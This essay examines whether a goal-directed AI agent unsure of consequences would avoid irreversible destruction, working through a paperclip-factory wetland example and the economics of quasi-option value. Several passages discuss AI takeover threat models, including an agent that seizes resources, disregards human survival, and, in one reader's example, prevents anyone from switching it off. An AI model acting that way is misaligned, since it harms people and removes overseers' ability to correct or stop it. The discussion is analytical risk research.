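# Would an agent that cannot foresee the consequences hold back? Limited foresight, open options and caution in goal-directed agents

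## The argument that an agent unsure of the consequences would hold back

A goal-directed agent is a system that chooses its actions by how well it expects them to serve a goal. Chess programs fit this description, and firms and people roughly fit it too. Researchers who study the risks of very capable artificial agents worry that such an agent, in pursuing its goal, may destroy much that the goal leaves out. Some writers reply that the agent would have its own reasons to hold back. They argue that it cannot foresee what it will later need, so for almost any goal, it would do badly to destroy things that might turn out to be useful. If they are right, a capable agent would be somewhat cautious about what it destroys, even if nobody had managed to make it care about the world.

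In this debate, caution means forgoing or delaying an action because the agent does not know its consequences well enough. An agent that stays off a field because it has no use for the land, or because its designers put up a fence, is not being cautious.

### A wetland beside a paperclip factory

Suppose an agent runs a paperclip factory, and its goal is to have as many paperclips made as possible over the long run. If it drains and levels the wetland beside the factory, it can add a production line there and make more paperclips within the year. The wetland has no known use in making paperclips, but it may turn out to have one. It may be holding back floods that would otherwise reach the factory, or cleaning the water that the wire-drawing machines use, or one of its plants may contain a compound that keeps steel from rusting. The agent can clear the wetland now, or leave it and decide again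 next year.

To compare the two, the usual model of such an agent has it work out expected values. For each action it lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the worth of each outcome by its probability, and adds up the results:

EV(action) = Σ probability(outcome, given the action) × worth(outcome)

It then takes the action with the highest total. The agent measures worth solely in paperclips, so the herons in the wetland count only if they affect the number of clips.

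In most models the agent also discounts the future. It multiplies the value of anything that arrives t years from now by γ to the power t, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a paperclip made ten years from now counts for about a third of one made today, and a paperclip made in fifty years for about half of one per cent. With γ at 0.99, the figures are about 90 and 61 per cent. A benefit that the wetland will yield in fifty years therefore counts for more than a hundred times as much to the agent with the higher γ, though both agents want paperclips and believe the same things about wetlands.

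Clearing the wetland is irreversible, meaning that the agent cannot undo the effects, or can undo them only with great difficulty. Engineers can flood a drained marsh again, but they cannot quickly bring back the peat or the species that lived there. An agent that waits keeps both options open, because it can still clear the wetland next year, and the case for caution rests on this difference.

The argument also rests on the agent's limited foresight, which can mean three different things. Under uncertainty, the agent can list the possible outcomes but does not know which will occur. For example, it has considered floods and given them some probability. Under short lookahead, the agent evaluates consequences only a few steps ahead, so it leaves out a flood twenty years away, however likely that flood is. Under unawareness, some possible outcomes are missing from the agent's list. For example,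 it has never considered that a marsh plant might stop rust, so it has not given that possibility any probability.

People who say that an agent "can't know what it will need" often fail to distinguish between uncertainty, short lookahead and unawareness. An uncertain agent includes a possible later use of the wetland in its calculation, which gives it a reason to wait. An agent that looks only a short way ahead leaves that use out. An unaware agent has nothing to weigh, unless it knows in a general way that its list of possibilities has gaps and makes some allowance for them. Worse foresight therefore doesn't automatically make an agent more careful, and in some cases it makes the agent much more reckless.

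### Russell's claim about what the goal ignores

*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), a comment published on the website Edge.org, contains a well-known short statement of the view that this argument opposes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard textbook on artificial intelligence, wrote that when a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, he wrote, the result may be highly undesirable. He likened the problem to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which somebody gets exactly what they asked for.

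The wetland example shows how this happens. If the total land is L and the part left as wetland is w, the factory has L − w. Paperclip output rises with factory land, so each hectare taken from w adds clips. The objective does not include w, so nothing offsets this gain, and the best value of w is zero. The agent removes the wetland only because it takes up land the factory could use. When a variable does not compete with the objective in this way, the optimiser has no reason to change it, which is presumably why Russell wrote "often" and not "always".

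In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with that risk, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) write that a sufficiently powerful system could threaten people's survival just by not valuing them, even if it were not hostile to them. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean systems that perform at or above the human level across a wide range of domains, including new ones.

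### The reply from limited foresight

The most direct answer to Russell is *AGI is likely to be cautious*, a post by the pseudonymous author PonPonPon (2023) on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. PonPonPon quotes Russell's sentence and denies that it describes realistic cases. The post argues that optimisers go to extremes only when they know their environment perfectly, and that no real agent does.

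An agent able to commandeer the resources of the whole solar system for a grand paperclip plan might first consider what it does not know. Undiscovered physics, far away or at a scale it does not yet understand, could make the plan a poor one. Another intelligence might detect the plan's power output and annihilate the agent. There may also be dangers it has not thought of. PonPonPon allows that the agent may find all of these so improbable that going ahead still has the higher expected value. But PonPonPon suspects that a fair share of intelligent agents would be wary of pushing unspecified variables to extremes, especially where they could not reverse the change. Such agents would devote themselves mainly to learning and surviving, and would make paperclips only from resources they were sure they could spare.

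In the land example, an agent that thinks the wetland may be useful later maximises the clips it gets from L − w hectares of factory plus some expected later benefit from w hectares of wetland. This answers Russell's claim in part, because his result depends on the wetland being left out of the objective. But it does not make the agent moderate, since how much it clears still depends on the size of the expected benefit. If every hectare cleared adds more clips than the agent expects to lose, the best w is zero, as before. If every hectare cleared loses more than it adds, the agent clears nothing. It stops part-way only if the trade-off changes as it clears more land, for instance because the first few hectares of marsh kept provide most of the flood protection.

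Readers of the post made similar objections. One said that PonPonPon had suggested the agent would be cautious without showing why caution would be optimal, or asking whether the search for information might itself drive the agent to extremes. Another gave the example of an agent that worries about unknown things in distant parts of the universe, and so has a reason to turn much of the Earth's resources into a better telescope and to prevent anyone from switching it off in the meantime. The same reader remarked that one can justify any action by imagining a powerful observer who will punish every alternative, so there must be some limit to what a mere possibility can justify.

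In reply, PonPonPon accepted that Russell may well be right about classical optimisation, in which one can set the variables to any values in any order, but argued that the real world is closer to reinforcement learning. There an agent acts step by step and learns from the rewards it receives, and its present state limits which states it can reach next. If a black hole swallows the Earth, no later action restores it. Such an agent can find out how good a state is by bringing it about or by building a model. Where many states are traps, trying them out is a poor method, and the agent does better to build its model from a few safe trials, each of which keeps as many later choices open as possible.

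The author called this obvious if one judges the agent by its worst case, but only plausible if one averages over possible worlds. The most "handwavy" part, according to the author, was the further idea that extreme states are more often irreversible. By the end of the exchange, the author was calling extremes a bit of a red herring, which left the simpler hypothesis that an intelligent enough agent avoids states it is not sure it can get back out of. Nothing returns the whole universe to an earlier state, so "reversible" has to mean that the agent can restore the part of the world it is reasoning about, at the scale it cares about. For example, a broken glass counts as reversible if the agent can mend it, even though it can't recover the heat.

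The post makes several further conjectures about which agents the argument could apply to. Caution may require fairly advanced intelligence, so an only slightly superhuman system might be incautious until it had improved itself, and could do harm in the meantime. The author also thinks caution is more likely with a larger discount factor, which fits the arithmetic above. The claim concerns caution that the agent reasons its way to. Designers can train a system to behave carefully in a toy environment that punishes rashness, but that system would have learned caution from the penalties, so its behaviour would be little evidence of what an intelligent agent works out unprompted.

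PonPonPon, whose post states the argument most directly, expects caution only to delay an unaligned agent, and writes that it "probably doesn't make our survival any more likely". A sufficiently intelligent agent could store humanity's DNA as a hedge, and would then no longer regard eliminating people as irreversible. PonPonPon's only comfort is that the agent might learn about the universe before eventually covering it in paperclips.

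### From keeping options to keeping people

Others have drawn a much more hopeful conclusion from the same starting point. Their argument concerns optionality, the range of possible futures that remain open. In rough outline, they consider an agent that expects to exist for a long time, can modify itself, cannot reliably predict what will matter in the distant future, and shares its world with other agents. It does not know what abilities it will have, what problems it will meet or which discoveries will matter, and it may doubt whether its present goals are the best ones. Committing early to one path would close off most of the alternatives before it had explored them. They conclude that the agent should keep many futures open, whatever its final goals are.

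This makes optionality an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues because it helps with many other goals. The literature calls an instrumental goal convergent when it serves a very wide range of final goals. The idea is better known from warnings about AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom used it to argue that extra resources and self-preservation help with nearly any set of goals, so many kinds of AI system would tend to acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety. An agent could keep its options open and acquire resources at the same time, for example by leaving the wetland standing but taking possession of it and the river upstream.

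A strategy's usefulness for many goals also doesn't settle what a given agent will do. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) formalized the idea of a convergent instrumental goal to test the claim that power is one. He concluded that the claim contains at least an element of truth but may have limited value for prediction. The same reservation applies to keeping options open. Doing so may help with most goals most of the time, but the paperclip agent may still do better by clearing this wetland this year.

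In the hopeful version of the argument, an agent that values open options would also preserve humans. People produce scientific discoveries, works of art and new ways of living, and ecosystems and other minds produce novelty too. An agent cannot generate all of this novelty alone, and it cannot tell in advance which parts will matter. Destroying the sources would shrink the range of possible futures, so the agent has a reason to leave them in place. It also has a reason to avoid coercing them, since coercion would narrow what they produce. Those who argue this way accept that the reason would lapse if people began to close off futures faster than they opened them. They also concede that nobody has a good way to measure how many futures are open, and that they have no proof that advanced agents would reason like this.

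That step changes two things. The first is whose options are meant. At the start, they are the agent's own, and they matter because they serve its goal. By the end, they belong to the world at large and include futures for which the agent has no use. A paperclip agent, for example, gains from a new alloy but not from a new kind of novel. The second is what the agent is unsure about. An agent that doubts whether it has the right goal has an obvious reason to avoid acts that would be terrible if that goal turned out to be wrong. But the agent in the wetland is certain that it wants paperclips, and is unsure only about how to get them.

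The hope that machines would find a use for people is much older than the talk of optionality. Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would depend on people to help them reproduce. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, gave an interviewer two reasons why machines might keep humans. He said that life resembles a tangled old program, from which it is very hard to remove every dependency. He also said that humanity is a kind of backup system, because if all the machines disappeared, it would be in people's nature to build their way up to a singularity again. Others have suggested that superintelligent machines would closely study their own origins, including human history, to work out what sort of aliens they might one day meet.

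These claims differ from the better-known argument that machines would gain more by trading with people than by harming them, because even a weak partner can do something at comparatively low cost. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that this assumes the machines could not, or would not, remove people and put a better trading partner in their place, as humans already clear forests to build homes. Their survey also cites Clark, who made the same point with British horses. The number of horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, when they ploughed fields and hauled wagons, and by 1924 the internal combustion engine had reduced it to below two million. There was always some wage at which the horses could have stayed in work, but it would not have paid for their feed.

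Vinge's backup argument withstands the comparison with horses better than the trade argument does. A backup is useful in situations nobody has foreseen, including those in which the substitutes also fail, so this is the closest of the older claims to the argument from limited foresight. It still gives people little assurance. A backup needs only enough people to start again, which may be a small and closely managed population. And a second singularity would be useful to machines of some kind, but hardly to the paperclip agent, unless people happened to build another machine with the goal of making paperclips.

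### The argument, premise by premise

Put together, and applied to the wetland, the argument runs as follows.

1. The agent's foresight is limited. It cannot tell everything that clearing the wetland might cost its goal.
2. The agent knows that its foresight is limited, and takes this into account when it chooses.
3. The agent will learn more, and will learn it in time to make use of it.
4. The destruction cannot be undone, or only at great cost.
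5. Waiting is the best way for the agent to keep the option of using the wetland later.
6. Keeping its own options open means leaving others alone.

Therefore the agent will leave the wetland alone, along with the people who live around it.

Each premise can be tested separately, since some may hold in a given case while others fail. A thorough survey of the marsh might leave the agent with so few unanswered questions that its remaining ignorance hardly matters. A planner that counts only the next four quarters has very limited foresight but does not take that into account. If the useful plant will be discovered only by accident a century from now, the agent learns nothing by waiting ten years. If the land were an ordinary gravel pit, the agent could clear it and later restore it. The agent might also have a better way than waiting to protect itself against a later need. Finally, an agent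 could satisfy all the earlier premises and keep every hectare of marsh, but still evict the families who fish there for disturbing the plants it wants to study.

That last case shows how much the argument depends on its final premise, that keeping the agent's options open also keeps other people safe. The earlier premises concern only the agent's own interest, and they establish at most that the agent has a reason to delay clearing the wetland. Without the final premise, that reason gives no one else grounds for reassurance. Defenders of the argument leave this premise unstated more often than any other.

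The premises also don't establish how strong the reason for delay is. Putting off an irreversible act has extra value because the agent can use what it learns later. Economists call this quasi-option value, and it can be large or negligible. An agent that waits forgoes the clips it would have made in the meantime, and it may lose its position as well. One reader of PonPonPon's post predicted that cautious agents would lose out to a more desperate one that did not stop to think. An agent can therefore accept that waiting has some value and still act now.

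The argument is a prediction about agents whose designers have done nothing in particular to make them careful. In *Humble Superintelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) instead considers designing for caution. He thinks that people might design superintelligent AI to be "humble, cautious, and multilateral", and should aim to do so. His proposal does not require caution to arise by itself. One reader of the 2023 post recommended dividing the work into small tasks, such as cutting the wire or folding the clip, and giving each to an agent that runs for a short time and then forgets everything. Another drew the same distinction, replying that this showed only that a very cautious system is possible, which is no evidence that reckless ones are unlikely.

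The suggestion is odd to find under that post, because the post deliberately gives the agent short lookahead. An agent that considers only the next fold will not spare the wetland in case it is needed later, since later needs play no part in its choices. It also will not plan to drain the wetland to make room for a factory. Its designers restrain it by removing the long lookahead that the argument for caution depends on.

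## Calculate what waiting is worth

Limited foresight may give the paperclip agent a reason to leave the wetland alone for now, but nobody can predict what it will do without knowing how strong that reason is. Economists found a way to calculate this in the 1970s, while studying whether governments should develop wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examined how uncertainty about environmental costs should affect such decisions, and Claude Henry published a closely related analysis the same year. The calculation applies to any decision-maker that has a goal, is considering something it cannot undo, and expects to learn more later.

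### The two-period model

The model has two periods, the present and the future, and in each one the decision-maker chooses how much of a tract of land to develop. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) sets out the model in a notation that the economist Michael Hanemann introduced later and that is easier to follow than the original. The share of the land developed in the first period is d₁, and the further share developed in the second is d₂. The decision-maker knows the first-period benefits, B₁(d₁), in advance. The second-period benefits, B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ), also depend on θ, which stands for whatever the decision-maker does not yet know, such as whether a plant on the land has a use. Benefits change in proportion to the share developed, so the best choice is always to develop all of the land or none of it. Development is irreversible, so if d₁ is 1, the land stays developed in the second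 period whatever the decision-maker finds out.

Suppose clearing the wetland now is worth 100 to the agent, measured in thousands of paperclips and discounted to the present. This year's production accounts for 10 of that and later years for 90, so clearing next year instead is worth 90. If the agent keeps the wetland, it gets nothing from it this year. Later, with probability 0.3, the wetland turns out to be worth 200 to the agent's goal, perhaps because one of its plants does stop rust. Otherwise it is worth 0.

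Fisher and Hanemann compare two assumptions about learning. Under one, the decision-maker learns nothing about θ before the second period, so it may as well fix both choices at the start. The value of a first-period choice is then

V*(d₁) = B₁(d₁) + max E[B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ)]

where E is the expected value and max means that the decision-maker takes the best available d₂. Under the other, it learns θ by the start of the second period and chooses d₂ afterwards:

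V̂(d₁) = B₁(d₁) + E[max B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ)]

The formulas differ only in the order of E and max. Without learning, the agent picks the one action that is best on average, whereas with learning it picks the best action in each case, and we then average the results over all cases.

Clearing the wetland now is worth 100 whether or not the agent learns more later, because it cannot act on what it learns. If it waits and learns nothing, it can keep the wetland for good, which is worth 0.3 × 200 = 60, or clear it next year for 90. Both are less than 100, so an agent that expects to learn nothing clears now. If it waits and learns whether the wetland is useful, it can keep a useful wetland and clear a useless one. That is worth 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 90 = 123, which is more than 100, so an agent that expects to learn this waits.

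The agent has the same goal, payoffs and probabilities in both cases, so only the prospect of learning changes its decision. Economists call this the irreversibility effect: a rational agent that expects to learn more commits itself less now. The result assumes that what the agent learns does not depend on whether it has cleared the land, which Fisher and Hanemann call a very important assumption. They think it usually holds, because people discover a plant's value by studying the plant and not by building on its habitat. The effect can fail where the agent can learn only by clearing.

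### The formula for quasi-option value

In Hanemann's notation, quasi-option value, the extra value that waiting has because the agent can learn, is

QOV = V̂(0) − V*(0)

or, written out,

QOV = E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

For the wetland, the quasi-option value is 123 − 90 = 33. An agent that waits without learning anything would clear the wetland next year in every case. If it learns whether the wetland is useful, it keeps it in the three cases out of ten where it is, and gains 200 instead of 90 in each, which comes to 0.3 × 110 = 33. Quasi-option value can never be negative, because an agent can always ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway.

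None of this requires the agent to dislike risk. The agent is risk-neutral throughout the calculation, so it is indifferent between 60 for certain and a 0.3 chance of 200.

Learning is worth something only if it could change what the agent does. If the plant could never be worth more than 80, the agent would clear next year whatever it found out, and the quasi-option value would be zero, even though the agent is uncertain and clearing is irreversible. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Graham-Tomasi (1993) proves a more general version of this for natural resource extraction. The prospect of better information reduces extraction only if some possible news would make the decision-maker regret having extracted so much and other possible news would not.

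Graham-Tomasi also allows for imperfect information. The decision-maker revises its probabilities after receiving a message, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. Suppose the agent commissions a survey of the marsh that gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. The survey reports a useful wetland with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. After such a report, the chance that the wetland is useful is 0.24/0.38, or about 63 per cent, so the agent keeps it, for an expected value of about 126. After the opposite report, the chance is only about 10 per cent, and the agent clears. Waiting for this survey is worth 0.24 × 200 + 0.62 × 90 = 103.8, only slightly more than clearing now. If the survey were right 75 per cent of the time, waiting would be worth 99, and the agent would clear at once. An agent that expects to learn something, but not very reliably,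 may therefore have no reason to wait.

### When the agent should clear at once

Let p be the probability that the wetland proves useful. With perfect learning, waiting is worth 200p + 90(1 − p), or 90 + 110p. This exceeds the 100 from clearing now only if p is above 1/11, about 9 per cent. Below that, the agent clears at once. At 5 per cent, waiting is worth 95.5, because the expected gain from learning is 5.5 and a year's delay reduces the value of clearing by 10.

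So the argument gives the agent a quantity to compare with what it would lose by delaying, and does not forbid irreversible acts. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher as writing that irreversibility does not by itself rule out an action, but reduces its benefits, which one then weighs against the costs in the usual way.

In their 1985 paper, Fisher and Hanemann reply to another economist, Myrick Freeman, who had doubted that quasi-option value is always positive. They say he confused it with the net benefit of preservation. At p = 0.05, the wetland's quasi-option value is 5.5, but the net benefit of waiting is 95.5 − 100 = −4.5. Fisher and Hanemann describe quasi-option value as a correction for a decision-maker that ignores what it may learn, much like a tax on developing now. At p = 0.3, such an agent values clearing at 100 and waiting at 90, so it clears.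 A charge of 33 for clearing now reduces the 100 to 67, and the agent waits, as it should. At p = 0.05, the charge is only 5.5, which leaves 94.5, so the agent still clears, which is also right.

An agent that already plans for what it will learn needs no such correction. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, stresses that quasi-option value is the gain from deciding in a better way, not a separate benefit of the land to be added to the others. If a designer built an agent to calculate the 123 and then gave it a further bonus of 33 for waiting, the designer would be counting the same gain twice. The agent would be more cautious than its goal warrants. A designer may want that, but limited foresight would not justify the second 33.

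Heavier discounting can also lead an agent to clear now. If it discounts all the later payoffs by a further 70 per cent, it values clearing now at 10 + 27 = 37 and waiting at 36.9.

Even when the agent waits, the wetland may not last long. In seven cases out of ten, the agent finds out that the wetland is useless and clears it next year. Those cases contribute 63 of the 123, so most of the value of waiting comes from clips that the agent will make on the drained site.

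Fisher and Hanemann's example, which they call partly realistic and partly hypothetical, concerns a wild relative of corn that botanists found in a remote mountainous part of Mexico. Unlike ordinary corn, it grows back each year without replanting. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, had estimated that a successful hybrid could save American farmers about $4 billion a year by avoiding seed and soil preparation costs of about $150 a hectare on 28 million hectares, though they called the figure highly conjectural. Fisher and Hanemann assume that preserving the habitat has a one-in-four chance of bringing any benefit, and that the benefit would be at most $6.82 billion. The expected future benefit is $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development, but the quasi-option value is still $0.328 billion. On these assumptions, a planner should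 develop the land now only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion.

Few researchers have estimated quasi-option value for real decisions, and their results vary. The OECD reports a study of Costa Rican forests in which Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that quasi-option value mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the benefits to other countries. Corrigan and colleagues asked 158 people about cleaner water in Clear Lake, Iowa. They estimated how much less people would pay for the improvement if getting it now meant giving up a year in which to learn more about its value. The difference was more than 75 per cent of the average total they were willing to pay. The studies used different methods and valued different goods, so neither is a guide to what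 an artificial agent would find.

### Value of information and other kinds of option value

The value of information is the most an agent would pay to learn something before it decides anything. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that quasi-option value is a different but related quantity. Fisher and Hanemann describe it as a conditional value of information because it measures what learning is worth to an agent that has not developed in the first period. They prove that it is at least as large as the unconditional value.

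The wetland example shows this. The agent's best plan is worth 123 with learning, but without learning its best plan is to clear now, which is worth 100. Information is therefore worth 23 to the agent, while the quasi-option value is 33. The agent should pay at most 23 for a perfect survey, because without one it would clear now rather than wait, which would be worth only 90. The next table gives the figures for other probabilities.

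| Probability that the wetland is useful | Waiting and learning | Waiting without learning | Quasi-option value | Value of information | Agent's choice if it can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95.5 | 90 | 5.5 | 0 | clears now |
| 1/11 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0 | indifferent |
| 0.3 | 123 | 90 | 33 | 23 | waits |
| 0.6 | 156 | 120 | 36 | 36 | waits |

The two values are equal in the last row because the agent would leave the wetland undeveloped in that case even if it expected to learn nothing. Hanemann adds that some of his conclusions need modifying when the agent can develop any fraction of the land instead of all or none.

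Economists also use "option value" for something that depends on risk aversion. A person who may want to visit a national park one day might pay more than the visit is worth to her on average to be sure that the park will be there, and the difference is her option value. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) describes this concept as essentially static, with a value that can be positive or negative. Quasi-option value concerns learning over time and is never negative. A paperclip agent that maximises expected clips has no option value of the risk-averse kind, but it can have a large quasi-option value.

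A third version comes from the theory of investment. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compare a firm's chance to build a factory with a financial option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. A firm that builds now gives up the chance to see how prices move first, and it should count that loss as a cost of building. Fisher argues that the value of being able to postpone is formally the same as quasi-option value, but the OECD cites Christian Traeger, who showed in 2014 that the two differ. Quasi-option value is the value of learning if one postpones, while the investment version is the net value of postponing when one can learn.

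The wetland example supports Traeger. In Fisher's derivation, the value of being able to postpone is the value of the best plan with learning minus that of the best plan without it, or 123 − 100 = 23. He then derives quasi-option value by cancelling the terms for acting at once, but those terms cancel only if the agent would wait whether or not it expected to learn. Here it would wait only if it expected to learn, so the value of being able to postpone is 23 but his quasi-option value is 33. The OECD's definition of quasi-option value, which subtracts the value of the best immediate commitment from the value of waiting, also gives 23. Anyone who takes a figure from this literature should therefore check which definition was used.

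### Flexibility and the number of good options

David Kreps, an economist, approached the subject from the agent's preferences in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). In his theory an agent chooses a menu today and one item from it later. He assumed that a menu is never worse than a smaller menu contained in it. He also assumed that if adding some items to a menu brings no gain, then adding them to a larger menu brings none either. Kreps proved that an agent with such preferences over a finite set of items behaves as if it valued each menu by

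U(menu) = Σₛ max u(item, s)

where s runs over a set of possible later states, and max picks the best item on the menu in each state. The outside observer does not have to supply these states, because Kreps derives a set of them from the agent's choices among menus.

For the wetland, waiting leaves the agent with the menu {clear, keep}, and clearing now leaves it with {clear}. If the agent were sure what it would later choose, the larger menu would be worth no more than its best item. It values the larger menu more highly only because it might clear in one state and keep in another, which is also where the 33 came from. Adding a third item that the agent would never pick, such as turning the marsh into a golf course, would make the menu longer but no more valuable. This is a problem for the claim that agents would want to keep as many futures open as possible, since on Kreps's account a future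 matters only if the agent might choose it. His ordering also doesn't measure how much more the larger menu is worth, so an agent can prefer that menu and still refuse to give up 10 for it.

Counting does have a place where people cannot give probabilities that they trust. The operational researcher Jonathan Rosenhead, with Martin Elton and Shiv Gupta, proposed such a measure for long-term planning in *Robustness and Optimality as Criteria for Strategic Decisions* (1972). They defined the robustness of a first decision as

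robustness = good end states still within reach ÷ all good end states

Suppose there are two good end states, a factory on the cleared site and a wetland that has proved useful. If the agent clears now, only the factory remains within reach, so the robustness is 1/2. If it waits, both remain within reach, so the robustness is 1. These scores are the same whether the wetland has a 30 per cent or a 1 per cent chance of being useful. At 1 per cent, an agent that followed this measure alone would wait and lose 8.9 on average. That may be acceptable if nobody believes the 1 per cent estimate, but somebody still has to decide which end states count as good, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

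### Degrees of reversibility

The two-period model treats clearing as irreversible, but most actions can be at least partly undone. Graham-Tomasi reports a definition by Robert Jones and Joseph Ostroy that allows for degrees of flexibility. One position is more flexible than another if, for any given amount of spending, the agent can reach a larger set of new positions from the first.

*Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (Schubert and Garfinkel, 2017), an essay for the effective altruism movement, gives a simpler measure. It defines the reversibility of a decision as 1 divided by the direct cost of going back. For a drained marsh, the direct cost includes flooding the land and bringing back its plants, but not the clips that the factory would stop making. If going back is impossible, the cost is infinite and the reversibility is zero.

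With this measure one can see how irreversible clearing must be before the agent has a reason to wait. Suppose the agent can restore a cleared wetland at a cost of c, and that it will learn whether wetlands like this are useful even if it has cleared this one. It clears now and gets 10 this year. If the wetland turns out useless, it gets another 90. If the wetland turns out useful, the agent restores it and gets 200 − c, provided that this is more than 90. The plan is worth

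10 + 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × (200 − c) = 133 − 0.3c

and this exceeds 123 if c is below about 33. An agent that can restore the marsh for 20 should clear it now, while one that would have to pay 50 should wait. Above 110, restoration is never worth the money, and clearing is as good as irreversible. A very capable agent may be able to restore things more cheaply than people can, so it may have less reason to wait.

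MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, points out that effects can also fade on their own, as when reeds grow back over an abandoned site. Waiting may also preserve an option only in part, since a delayed project may lose some of its benefit each year, or its opportunity may pass altogether. If the agent's permit to drain the wetland might lapse during the year, waiting is worth 60 plus 63 times the chance of keeping the permit, so the agent does better to clear now once the risk of losing it exceeds about 37 per cent. MichaelA concludes that delay can be better only if one expects to have better information later, or expects the action itself to become more worthwhile. Schubert and Garfinkel similarly say that reversibility does not matter if one is already certain or has no way of learning more.

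Schubert and Garfinkel also consider decisions that come up repeatedly. If a social movement can take a hard-to-reverse step at any time, and the chance of its doing so never falls below some minimum, however low, it will almost certainly take the step eventually. The same would hold for an agent that decides each year whether to clear the wetland. With a 2 per cent chance of clearing each year, the wetland has an 87 per cent chance of being gone within a century. Eventual clearing is no longer almost certain only if the yearly chance falls towards zero quickly enough, for example because the agent has established that the marsh is worth more to it than the land.

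### The irreversibility effect in an experiment

The model describes what a rational agent should do, and people do not always behave rationally. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) tested whether people behave as the model prescribes. Students made two successive choices, the first presented as choosing a portfolio and the second as an investment. The experimenters varied how much information the students could expect before the second choice, and observed how far they committed themselves in the first. Students who expected more information took less irreversible positions, as Henry's theory predicts, and Rauchs and Willinger report strong support for the effect.

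The experiment is some evidence that people can reason this way without being taught the formula. But the experimenters had designed the task so that waiting could bring information. The paperclip agent would have to recognise for itself that it might learn something about the marsh by waiting a year, and estimate how much.

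## Check whether the agent has a better move than waiting

In the worked example the paperclip agent leaves the wetland alone, because waiting is worth 123 to it and clearing now is worth 100. But those were its only two moves, and the example's conditions favoured waiting: the agent learned about the wetland without doing anything, the site was still free a year later, nothing else could do what the living wetland does, and the agent chose correctly once it knew the facts. If any one of these conditions changes, the agent may destroy the wetland even though it would still gain from keeping its options open.

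### Epstein's condition

An agent that expects to learn more usually commits itself less, but there are exceptions, and *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a condition for finding them. In its model, an agent makes a first choice x₁, such as how much land to clear. The agent then receives a message about the unknown state of the world, z, and makes a second choice x₂ from the options x₁ has left open. One source of messages is more informative than another if every possible user would do at least as well with it. For example, a survey that is right 80 per cent of the time is more informative than one that is right 75 per cent of the time.

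Let ξ be the probabilities that the agent gives to the states of the world after it has read the message. The most it can then expect is

J(x₁, ξ) = max Σ ξᵢ U(x₁, x₂, zᵢ)

where U is the worth of the outcome and max picks the best x₂ still available. Epstein's condition concerns the slope of J with respect to x₁, which is how much a little more clearing now would add to the agent's later prospects, given the beliefs ξ. If that slope is a concave function of ξ, better information lowers the best x₁ or leaves it unchanged. If the slope is convex, better information raises the best x₁ or leaves it unchanged. If it is neither, the direction depends on which sources of information one compares.

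This is because better information spreads out the beliefs the agent may end up with, without changing their average. An agent that now gives the marsh a 30 per cent chance of being useful will end at 0 or 100 per cent after a perfect survey, and nearer to 30 after a poor one. The value of clearing a little more now is a concave function of the belief the agent ends up with, so spreading out those beliefs lowers the average value for an agent that expects the better survey.

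Epstein proves that the irreversibility effect always holds when the agent must clear everything or nothing, as in the wetland example. He gets the same result for a planner who can pave any share of some farmland now and more later, but can never restore what has been paved. In that case, the total benefit is the sum of the benefits in the two periods, and each has diminishing returns.

The effect can reverse when an agent wants steady results. In Epstein's example, a person divides her wealth between spending in three periods. Her savings earn a known return at first and then an uncertain one, which she may learn about before her second choice. Saving keeps her options open because she can't get back money she has spent. If she expects to learn more, she has a reason to save more so that she can use what she learns. But the information also improves her prospects, so she can afford to spend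 more now. The outcome depends on her relative risk aversion, α, which in this model also measures how much she dislikes uneven spending. The prospect of learning makes her save more if α is below 1 and less if α is above 1.

The same thing can happen in the factory. Suppose the agent has 1,000 coils of wire for three years of production. In the third year, new machines will make either four times as many clips per coil as usual or a quarter as many, with equal probability. If the agent values each year's output at the square root of the number of clips, α is 1/2. It then keeps 719 coils after the first year if it expects to learn nothing about the machines, and 738 if it expects to know how good they are before the second year. If it values each year's output at minus 1 divided by the number of clips, α is 2, and one very lean year outweighs several good ones. It then keeps 711 coils if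 it expects to learn nothing and 703 if it expects to learn, so the prospect of learning makes it use more wire in the first year.

The agent in the wetland example is not an exception of this kind, because it adds up clips and does not care how evenly they arrive. But it could become one if a designer gave it a goal with steeply diminishing returns in each year, perhaps to make it less greedy.

Economists disagree about how much such exceptions matter. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the effect holds widely and that Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary. But Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, state that the condition is both necessary and sufficient. The two papers seem to be answering different questions. Where the slope is neither concave nor convex, no rule can cover every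 survey, but a particular agent awaiting a particular survey may still hold back.

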